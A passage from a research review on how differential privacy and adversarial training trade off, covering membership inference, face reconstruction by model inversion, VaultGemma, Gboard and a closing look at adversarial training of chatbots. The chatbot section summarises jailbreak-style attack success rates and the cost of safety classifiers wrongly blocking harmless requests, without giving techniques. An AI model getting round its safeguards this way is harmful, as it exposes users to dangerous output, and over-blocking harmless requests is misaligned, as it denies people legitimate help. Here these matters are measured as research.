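Let μ = σ = 1 and n = 5. At ρ = 0.5 the ratio is 5.6, so adversarial training leaks far more. At ρ = 2 the second term is exactly 1 and the ratio is nearly zero. When ρ exceeds 2μ and there are enough examples, the gap becomes negative, meaning the loss is higher on training records than on new ones, and an attacker can exploit that difference too.

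The favourable case, ρ = 2μ, has little practical value because an attacker can make inputs of one class look exactly like inputs of the other, so no classifier can be robust. Hayes accepts that such alterations change the correct answer. For radii below μ, where robustness is possible, adversarial training leaks more once the number of examples, n, exceeds a threshold, which is about 1.1 when ρ = 0.5.

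In experiments on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8, robust networks trained on only 200 to 500 images resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. Larger training sets reduced the leak for both, but much faster for ordinary networks, so robust networks leaked more with the usual amount of data. More data therefore improves privacy as well as accuracy, and a robust network needs more of it than an ordinary one to reach the same level of either.

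### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

Two studies from 2026 link privacy and robustness through a different attack, model inversion. The attacker has full access to a face-recognition network and uses an image generator to search for a picture that the network assigns to a particular person. A separate classifier then checks whether the picture shows that person. Neither study uses DP as a privacy defence, so the results do not show that DP weakens robustness.

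In July, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* compared three defences meant to reduce how much a network retains about its training images. An undefended network leaked 88% of the faces and kept 90% accuracy when an attacker could change pixel values by about an eighth of a brightness level. The defence with the least leakage leaked 19%, but its accuracy under the same attack was 0%. Across datasets and networks, clean accuracy and robust accuracy at several small perturbation radii together predicted leakage with an R² of about 0.95.

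The researchers also tested whether the link is causal. They trained ten networks and gave a random half of them an extra loss term that rewards the faint patterns adversarial examples exploit. In those networks, leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%. Their explanation is that a robust network relies on features people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and an attacker needs those features to draw a face.

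Adversarially trained networks at first seemed to contradict this, since they leaked less than their robustness predicted. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, published in October, attribute much of the discrepancy to weak testing. They changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, which raised the leakage of one leading defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. They also had an adversarially trained classifier judge the same pictures:

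| Attacked network | Faces recognised by ordinary judge | Faces recognised by robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82% | 46% |
| Adversarially trained | 43% | 90% |

Adversarial training halves the leakage according to one judge and doubles it according to the other. Smith and colleagues treat neither result as the truth. A robust judge may be biased towards pictures made from a robust network because both rely on similar features, so human judges would be a useful check. With the stronger attacks and the robust judge, robustness predicted leakage better among defences not used to fit the formula, and the share of variation it explained rose from about 60% to 74%.

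Model inversion and membership inference can also give opposite results. In the July study, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels resisted inversion, although membership inference against such networks should be easy. Inversion recovers what many photographs of a person have in common. DP that treats each photograph as a separate record would not necessarily prevent this, because it allows a network to learn what many records share.

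### Whether private networks are easier to fool

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD, at ε below 5. Clean accuracy was 96.5% with privacy and 99.1% without. Under a PGD attack with a radius of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the gap grew to nearly 20 points. The private network was also less accurate on images with ordinary, non-adversarial corruption, averaging 75% across 31 kinds, compared with 91% for the non-private network. Changing only the brightness reduced the private network's accuracy to 28%.

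But the researchers found settings in which DP seemed to help. With a high clipping threshold C, accuracy under a strong single-step attack levelled off as the attack radius grew, and it levelled off at a higher value when C was larger. They suggested that the extra noise had led training to a more robust solution.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) attributed the effect to gradient masking. PGD and single-step attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If that gradient is zero almost everywhere or highly unstable, it gives the attack no useful direction, and the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist close to the image. In the networks suspected of gradient masking, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large.

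To check, Boenisch and colleagues used the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified. With alterations of length 1, the attack succeeded on 19.1% of images against an ordinary MNIST network and on 95.3% against one private network that had appeared to resist PGD. A 2025 survey cites this as a rise in membership inference from 19% to 95%, but the original figures are success rates for adversarial examples.

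Their results also depend heavily on C. At a noise multiplier of σ = 1.3, the boundary attack succeeded on 21.6% of images with C = 1 and on 86.9% with C = 10. Both networks have the same privacy guarantee, because ε depends on the noise relative to C, not on C itself. Raising C tenfold at a fixed learning rate makes the noise in every update ten times larger, which harms the network without improving privacy.

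Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layer on CIFAR-10, at ε = 2. With the privacy guarantee fixed, changing only the learning rate raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but lowered robust accuracy at ρ = 2 from 81.0% to 27.0%, so a developer who tuned only for clean accuracy would choose the less robust network.

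They also offer a theoretical reason why clipping might help. In a linear problem where one class is more spread out than the other, the harder class has more influence in ordinary training and moves the decision boundary towards the position that is best for that class. Clipping gives every example about the same influence, which moves the boundary to its position in the best robust classifier for some radius. The analysis assumes that only the boundary's position is trained and that no noise is added. The radius at which the private classifier is best may also differ from the one the developer cares about.

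The studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. The last two columns give the share of images that the network still classified correctly under attack. For Boenisch and colleagues, the share counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Study and data | Trained privately | Attack | Ordinary | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues, MNIST, C = 1 | Whole network | PGD, ρ = 26 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
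| Boenisch and colleagues, MNIST, C = 1 | Whole network | Boundary, length 1 | 80.9% | 78.4% |
| Boenisch and colleagues, MNIST, C = 10 | Whole network | Boundary, length 1 | 80.9% | 13.1% |
| Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10, tuned for clean accuracy | Final layer | PGD, ρ = 4 | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10, tuned for robustness | Final layer | PGD, ρ = 4 | 53.6% | 68.9% |
| Bu and Zhang, CelebA faces | Whole network | PGD, ρ = 2 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

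The private network does clearly better in only one row, where the researchers tuned it for robustness and trained only the final layer. All their attacks in that experiment used gradients, and they did not test the boundary attack. Gradient masking still seems unlikely, because repeated steps did slightly more damage than a single step, and accuracy fell to about 1% at ρ = 16. The advantage may not come from privacy, because Bu and Zhang found that clipping without noise also gave networks about as robust as ordinary ones, or more so.

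In one experiment, all the layers of a pretrained network were trained to recognise smiling faces. Small alterations to the images fooled the versions trained with and without DP almost equally. The experiment did not include a search for the most robust settings, but it is the case closest to normal use, and it gives no reason to rely on DP as a defence against adversarial examples.

### How privacy noise can help an attacker

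In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (March 2026), Xu and Chen analysed why noise might make a network easier to fool. DP-SGD adds random numbers to the parameters at every update. These numbers accumulate, so the parameters grow in directions unrelated to the task. An attacker can exploit this noise in the same way as the noise in the averaging classifier, which came from having few samples.

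Xu and Chen prove an upper bound on the loss under attack. The bound contains a term proportional to √(Td) times the standard deviation of the noise, where T is the number of updates and d is the number of coordinates in each part of the input. A higher bound does not prove that the loss itself is higher. In their simulations, the loss under attack was higher with more noise, but only for some groups in the data.

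They also trained networks on real images at ε = 3. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 58% and accuracy under PGD at ρ = 4 was 3%. They give no matching figure for an ordinary network. Ordinary networks are also close to 0% under such attacks, so the 3% figure is weak evidence on whether privacy reduced robustness.

### Joint training with one privacy budget

Adversarial training can replace each record with an altered copy without weakening the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD. The attack on a record uses only that record and the current parameters, which the proof for DP-SGD already treats as public. A joint training step can run PGD separately on each example in the batch and then apply the usual DP-SGD step to the altered copies. Adding or removing a record still changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, so the same noise gives the same ε. DP-Adv, a method from 2021, trains this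 way and works with any attack and any private optimiser.

This argument fails for several common variations. Some forms of adversarial training use both the clean image and its altered copy. If the developer clips the two gradients separately, one record can contribute up to 2C, and the developer must double the noise to keep the guarantee. Combining the gradients before clipping avoids this, as De's group did when it averaged the gradients for 16 versions of an image. An alteration shared by the whole batch breaks the guarantee, as batch normalisation does, because each record then affects the gradients of all the others.

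Generated images are harder to use with DP. They produced most of the recent gains in robust accuracy, but a generator trained on the private images without DP would pass the classifier information about them that the privacy accounting doesn't cover. The developer would have to train the generator with DP too or use one trained on public data. Early stopping also uses private data if the held-out images are private.

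Clipping may also do more harm than in ordinary private training, because the attack alters examples to raise their loss, and examples with a high loss tend to have large gradients. The same threshold then removes more of the useful signal, and raising the threshold adds more noise.

Joint training limits the membership leak that adversarial training would otherwise cause. When half the tested records are members, DP limits the accuracy of any membership attack to exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), ignoring δ. That is 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2. The best attack in Song's CIFAR-10 experiment was 75.7% accurate, which a guarantee of ε = 1 would rule out but ε = 2 would not.

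Combining the two methods slows training by less than the product of their separate slowdowns. PGD uses the gradient with respect to each image, which a normal backward pass computes for the whole batch at once. Only the final parameter gradient has to be computed separately for each example, which is slower. With ten attack iterations, the attack takes about as much computation as 20 forward passes, and an ordinary update takes about as much as 3. If privacy makes the update ten times slower, a joint update takes about 50, or 17 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 77 times if the slowdowns multiplied.

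### The cost of both in data and accuracy

The Gaussian model shows how the two data requirements can combine. The earlier worked example has 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5 and ρ = 0.5. Its averaging classifier can be made private at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 by clipping every record to length 510, which is typical for these inputs, and adding noise to the average. Replacing one record moves the average by at most 1,020/n, so the Gaussian mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4,940/n to each coordinate.

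| Goal | Records without privacy | Records at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% clean accuracy | 1 | about 990 |
| 99% robust accuracy | 9 | about 3,000 |

Using both methods together takes more data than using either alone, but less than multiplying their separate increases would suggest. Robustness requires the noise in the classifier to be about a third as large as it could otherwise be. This takes nine times as many records when the noise comes from sampling, but only three times as many when most of it is added for privacy, as in the last column. These figures apply to one simple algorithm, and a better private algorithm might need fewer records.

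Bu and Zhang report accuracy for the two methods combined on CIFAR-10, again with a pretrained network and a newly trained final layer. They used alterations of up to ρ = 2 in adversarial training and tested with twenty steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ρ = 4 | Robust accuracy, ρ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2, clean images, tuned for clean accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
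| ε = 2, clean images, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| ε = 2, adversarial training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8, adversarial training | 91.7% | 78.6% | 57.8% |
| No privacy, adversarial training | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |

Adding privacy at ε = 2 to adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and robust accuracy at ρ = 8 by 13 points. At ε = 8, the losses are about 2 and 9 points. Because privacy lowers robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy here, a developer who measured only clean accuracy would underestimate the loss.

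Adversarial training did not help against every attack. When alterations were limited by length, the private network at ε = 2 that had trained on clean images, with settings tuned for robustness, was more robust than the one with adversarial training. At a limit of 1, the network trained on clean images had an accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 38.6% for the other.

The robust accuracies in the table look too high to accept without further tests. Training only a final layer supposedly gave 67.0% at ρ = 8 without privacy, whereas Gowal's group reached 65.9% by training all of a very large network on hundreds of thousands of extra images. The pretraining was not designed to resist attacks, and twenty steps of PGD are a weaker test than AutoAttack. An attack on the pretrained features instead of the pixels would explain the high accuracies, since the remaining classifier is linear and much easier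 to defend. The differences between rows may still be a fair guide to how much privacy reduces accuracy, but the accuracies need to be confirmed under AutoAttack, with changes to the pixels and with every layer trained.

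## Evidence from released models and systems in use

Organisations that release a model or run a service rarely train it both with and without a defence, as researchers can in a benchmark experiment, so their results show what is achievable at scale but seldom isolate the defence's effect on accuracy or data needs. VaultGemma, Google's language model trained with differential privacy, scores well below recent ordinary models of similar size, and privacy is probably the main reason but not the only one. In a comparison closer to a controlled test, a new model for Google's phone keyboard worked as well as the old one while giving a stronger privacy guarantee. For adversarial training of language models, the published rates of successful attacks have fallen somewhat, but they do not measure any accuracy lost or extra data needed to achieve this.

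### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so the guarantee covers all of a short email but only one piece of a long report at a time. Each repetition of a text also counts as a separate record. Google used documents from most sources fewer than three times, but those from some sources up to seven times. By group privacy, a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times has a guarantee of only ε = 14, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of 1.2 million.

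In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw that sequence. If the fact occurs in many sequences, VaultGemma can generally learn and repeat it, even if it is someone's home address. They say that a guarantee for each user, rather than for each sequence, would be better wherever the developer knows which data belong to whom.

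### How Google trained it

VaultGemma was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the largest Gemma 2 model. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. In total, it processed 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data.

The huge batches make the noise tolerable. The noise multiplier was σ = 0.61. After division by the batch size, the noise in the average gradient has a total length of about 4% of the clipping threshold, even though it covers a billion parameters. With batches of 4,096 and the same σ, the noise would be nearly five times the threshold.

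Google also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens, because shorter sequences need less computation and so allow larger batches. This improved accuracy but reduced the amount of text that counts as one record. The final loss was within 1% of the value Google had predicted from its scaling laws for private training, so developers can apparently plan such a run in advance.

### The memorisation test

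Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as exactly memorised if every token matched and as approximately memorised if it differed by at most 10%. They found no memorisation of either kind in VaultGemma, but found some in every non-private Gemma model they tested.

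Newer Gemma models memorise less than older ones even without DP, because Google has changed how it trains them. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 architecture and recipe, so those changes cannot explain its result. With no matches in a million attempts, the true match rate for similar text is very probably below about three in a million. But the test detects only near-verbatim copying. A membership attack could still succeed, because it needs only a slight difference in the model's confidence.

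### VaultGemma's scores

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which they call its non-private counterpart, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. They report each model's scores as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
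| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

On three further tests, VaultGemma scored 7 to 12 points below Gemma 3. Google concludes that differentially private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This slightly overstates VaultGemma's performance. Over the six tests with a score for GPT-2, VaultGemma averages 43% and GPT-2 46%, although GPT-2 is 50% larger.

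The loss is greatest on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a fact instead of choosing from a few options. This fits the finding of Ramesh and colleagues that private training makes rare facts hard to learn. Their comparison of VaultGemma with other models, in percentages of correct claims, also covers science and a random sample of older articles:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
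|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did far better than GPT-2 on AI topics, as expected, since most of those topics did not exist when GPT-2 was trained. It did no better on science, even though its training data probably included the relevant articles and GPT-2's could not have.

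Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained with a newer recipe, while Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. Either difference could account for part of the gap, so neither model is a proper control. Still, the two comparisons show fairly similar losses of about 5 to 11 points on these articles. To isolate the effect of privacy, Google would have to train VaultGemma again without clipping or noise, and it reports no such run.

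Even that control, a comparison of two one-billion-parameter models, would measure the loss from privacy only at a given model size. The loss is much larger for a developer with a fixed amount of computation. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the usual rule for non-private training. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter and token, its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A developer who used the same computation without privacy, and followed the usual rule, would get a model with about 50 billion parameters.

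Google does not seem to have released a larger successor to VaultGemma. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

### Private training for phone keyboards

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses a small language model to correct typing and suggest words. Google trains this model by federated learning, in which many devices contribute to a shared model while their owners' data stay hidden from the developer. In the older system, each phone computed gradients itself and sent them to Google. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a new system that moves this work to Google's servers:

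1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, where outsiders can check how it adds noise.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads them with a rule that only this program may process them.
3. A key service gives the decryption keys only to that program, and only inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor that hides its memory from the people running the machine and can prove which code it is executing.
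4. The program trains the model with DP and releases only the noisy results.

Users normally have to trust the developer to follow the procedure that the privacy proof covers. Here, outsiders can verify which program ran. They still have to trust the hardware, though, and trusted execution environments have known weaknesses.

The new system also needs less noise, because it spreads the training over more phones. The old system could use a phone only while it was charging, on WiFi and free to finish the computation. When Google trained a Japanese model with the old system for 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used the data from all of them.

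When more phones take part, each one contributes less often, so less noise is enough to hide its influence. With all the data already on the server, Google can also space out each phone's contributions as far as possible, which reduces the noise further. Daly and colleagues give the figures for an English model after 5,000 rounds of training, with 6,500 phones in each round:

| | Old system | New system |
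|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any phone took part in | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for the same budget | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The noise falls by 46% with no change in the privacy guarantee. Theory predicts that more data can make up for the harm from noise, and this is an example from a product in use. The accounting also covers everything a phone contributes over the whole run, which is a more natural unit than a 1,024-token sequence.

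Google then ran a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. One group used the existing English model and another used a model from the new system. The new model had about a third of the privacy budget and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Daly and colleagues say in their abstract that the new system gives better accuracy, but the live test showed no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions.

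"A third of the budget" also sounds like more than it is. Google measures the budget on a scale called zCDP, where the value z shrinks with the square of the noise. A standard formula converts it to ε:

ε = z + 2√(z · ln(1/δ))

The old model had z = 0.641 and the new one has z = 0.215. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these correspond to ε ≈ 8.3 and ε ≈ 4.7, so the privacy budget fell by a little under half when measured in ε, as it was for VaultGemma.

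This test has the control group that VaultGemma lacks, but both groups used private models, so it does not show how much better a model trained without differential privacy would be. It does show that Google could strengthen the privacy guarantee without making the keyboard noticeably worse, partly by using data from more phones. The models are tiny by current standards, with at most 10 million parameters, so the result is little evidence of how well private training works for large language models.

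### Private code completion

JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, has tested DP on a code-completion model, a research prototype that it has not put into its products. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) started from Mellum, a four-billion-parameter model trained on public code. They fine-tuned two copies on JetBrains's own code, one normally and one with DP-SGD, training only a small set of added parameters. They scored the completions by overlap with the real code, by another language model's judgement, and by the longest run of matching lines.

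| Model | Overlap | Model's judgement | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned normally | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned at ε ≈ 30 | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The private model kept 92% of the improvement in overlap and 70% to 73% of the improvement on the other two measures. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences between the fine-tuned models statistically insignificant. That may be true of overlap, but the differences on the other two measures are several times larger than the paper's reported margins of error.

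A membership attack had an AUC of 0.901 against the normal model and 0.606 against the private one. Guessing would give 0.5, so the private model still leaks a little. At ε ≈ 30, the formal guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about ten trillion, so the case for this model's privacy depends on the attack test, and a stronger attack might do better.

It is also hard to tell how much the privacy method lowered the model's score, because the normal model was trained on 8 million examples and the private one on only 80,000. The smaller dataset may explain some of the lower score and some of the difference in leakage. Fine-tuning a third model normally on the same 80,000 examples would have separated the effects. The experiment does show that a model with good public pretraining can gain a lot from a fairly small private dataset, even with clipping and noise, as did the benchmark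 experiments on images.

### The dispute over the US census

Government statisticians face a similar choice when they publish tables, and in the United States that choice has become a political dispute. The Census Bureau used DP to protect the 2020 Census results, and its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that some users objected that the noise made the figures less accurate and less trustworthy. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned random noise from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It gives accuracy and objectivity as its aims but cites no evidence about the size of the errors. The agencies must now make their figures coarser, for instance by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. In *An American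 privacy emergency*, a reply cosigned by other researchers, Dwork (2026) attributes the order to politics and predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. The reply uses an example to show that coarse but exact figures can still reveal what they are meant to hide. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with a brewery and a bottling company, and only North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler are publicly owned. Staff totals by town, trade and ownership each combine two firms, but anyone can add the North Bend total to the publicly owned total, subtract the bottling total, and get exactly twice the staff of North Bend's brewery. The ban has also indefinitely delayed new results from the American Community Survey, according to a September letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of over 800 organisations that use census data. Since the law does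 not allow the agencies to publish the confidential data as they are, noisy statistics should be compared with coarser, missing or late ones.

### Training language models against manipulated prompts

Developers also use adversarial training on the language models behind chatbots and other products. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers create attacks to draw harmful behaviour out of a model and then train the model to refuse. The principle is the same as for images, but differences in the method change its costs and how they can be measured.

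Developers can train image models against the worst alteration that PGD finds within an agreed perturbation radius, and compare results at that radius. Text has no comparable radius, because changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, while a complete rewrite can leave the request the same. Developers of text models therefore train on known attacks, and the resulting robustness depends on how well those attacks represent what attackers will try next.

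For adversarial training, a language model needs prompts paired with suitable responses instead of extra images, and another language model can write these in large numbers. Variety is a bigger problem than quantity, because ten thousand versions of one attack may teach the model little about a new one. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers routinely find new methods that work on new models, despite progress in 2025 in making adversarial training more efficient and effective.

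Prompts are also harder to label than images. An altered image normally keeps its original label, but someone has to decide which prompts the model should refuse, and harmless prompts can closely resemble attacks, as when a history student and a would-be poisoner ask about the same chemical.

The main published measure is the success rate of prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues define prompt injection as giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. One study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from the public. Success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 fell over time, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

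Suppose every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others. Then a success rate of one half within ten attempts means

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 6.7%. A model that resists 93% of single attempts can therefore look well defended in one test and poorly defended in another. At the same p, a hundred attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some attacks work nearly every time and others never do, but a rate without the number of attempts means very little.

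These figures do not measure how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because the models differ in size, training data and much else, and developers usually combine several safeguards. For example, some train a separate classifier to block suspicious prompts or harmful answers. The classifier leaves the language model unchanged, so it need not reduce the model's general ability, but it can block harmless requests. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the attack examples and test both versions behind the same classifiers.

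The attack success rates also do not measure the equivalent of clean accuracy. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a low rate is a good result only if the model still answers harmless requests and performs as well as before on ordinary tasks.

Small rates of wrongful refusal matter because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier that stops 90% of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would stop 90 attacks and block about 1,000 harmless requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm an attack could do. Blocking that many harmless requests may be acceptable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent rude language.

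## How practitioners and official guidance weigh the costs

Surveys give no reliable figure for how many organisations use adversarial training or differential privacy. Surveys of defences in general find few in use. Practitioners interviewed about the reasons mention lost accuracy, but they also lack time and knowledge, and often nobody is responsible for the problem. Official guidance describes the loss of accuracy and lets each developer decide how much to accept.

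### Surveys of people who build models

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems against attack. The researchers also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning, seven were attacks that reveal training data, and only two were adversarial examples. (The published answers total 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and the sample included no startups.

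In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues asked 21 data scientists and engineers what kept them from defending their models. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and 20 had implemented no defence. Since the paper counts both adversarial training and differential privacy as defences, at most one participant had used either.

Courses and project requirements rarely covered attacks on models, and participants often assumed that another team would deal with them. One participant who worked in military intelligence thought a proper defence would take three or four specialists and "millions of dollars a year". Nobody knew of a ready-made tool. One participant thought customers would accept a less accurate model if an attack could make the whole project collapse, but another said that a bank would not, because lower accuracy would lose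 it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead.

The earlier *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found more defences, with a mitigation specific to machine learning coming up in eight of 15 interviews. The results may differ mainly because the two studies counted different things. Practitioners in the earlier study often had such a measure in their training pipeline but did not think of it as security, so they could easily have left it out if asked directly about defences.

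Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). About 17% said their AI systems had already been circumvented, but only five people described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of these attacks were evasion, and participants doubted that two of the three were deliberate. People who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs, that the attack did not fit their application, or that nobody would bother. Those who considered membership inference irrelevant commonly cited their application or a lack of sensitive data. These can be good reasons for not using a defence. The questionnaire did not mention adversarial training or DP, so the survey does not show what share of practitioners use either.

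### Studies of differential privacy users

Two interview studies of practitioners cannot be used to estimate how common DP is, because both selected participants by whether they had used it. *Lessons Learned* (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners at nine organisations that had not deployed DP, and only two of them had even a non-technical familiarity with it. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) interviewed 16 people who had all built or evaluated a real deployment.

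People who have tried to deploy DP describe problems beyond accuracy. Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek (2018), in *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy*, report that the US Census Bureau struggled to find qualified staff, choose ε, and get tools to check that its programs were correct. Amin and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, argue that DP's focus on the worst case has kept it out of everyday data work. Before using DP, an organisation has to answer much the same difficult privacy questions that DP was supposed to make unnecessary: how much one person can contribute, whether to protect a person or a single record, and how to add up the leakage from every use of the data.

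### What self-selected samples cannot show

Most of these researchers recruited through their own contacts, online communities or a freelancing site. People who care about security are more likely to answer a survey about it, which can greatly distort the results. Suppose 10% of practitioners use some defence and are five times as likely to respond as the rest. About 36% of respondents would then be users. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

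This selection occurred in Grosse's 2022 survey, where nine people declined after looking at the questionnaire because they knew too little about the topic, had never encountered it or thought it irrelevant to their field. Mink's group avoided part of the problem by not mentioning security when recruiting, but the freelancers they recruited from one website may still differ from employees at a large company.

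*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that about two thirds expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. The sample is so small that even if it had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 90%. The respondents were volunteers from a cybersecurity conference and a university's alumni network. The survey also covered only their expectations, and experiments are needed to measure the actual effect on accuracy.

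Mink's interviews show that some teams reject defences because of lost accuracy and that others never get as far as considering it, but they cannot establish which group is larger.

### NIST on the conflict between accuracy and robustness

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues write that the proposed defences against evasion all involve "inherent trade-offs between robustness and accuracy" and require additional computation during training. They describe designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate as an open problem.

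"Inherent" is stronger than the benchmark evidence supports, since generated images and longer training recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This warning concerns accuracy and computation, while guides to AI security more often warn that adversarial training needs more data.

Vassilev and colleagues mention DP as a defence against targeted poisoning, but caution that it may make a model less accurate and that developers must weigh this for each application. They also suggest controlling access to the training data, checking it for suspicious records, and keeping a verifiable history of where it came from. Because DP-SGD did poorly against poisoning in experiments, these measures are a better first choice for a developer worried only about poisoning.

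The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend a level of acceptable risk, because that level depends on the application. It therefore sets no minimum for robust accuracy and no limit on how far clean accuracy may drop.

### Judging a claim of differential privacy

NIST Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), is a separate guide for people who must decide whether to believe a claim of DP. It arranges the questions they should ask as a pyramid. The top level covers ε and the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee covers a person or only a single record. The middle covers things that can undermine the guarantee, such as an incorrect algorithm or program. The bottom covers the security of the raw data and whom the data subjects have to trust. This level matters because a small ε gives little protection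 if an employee can copy the original files.

The guide is also voluntary, and it does not prescribe one value of ε for every purpose. In practice, it helps readers see what a privacy claim leaves out. For example, "trained with differential privacy" omits the value of ε, and "ε = 2" doesn't specify the unit of data being protected. VaultGemma's announcement gave both, which made it possible to calculate how little protection a text repeated in seven training sequences receives.

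### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Providers must ensure that these systems achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

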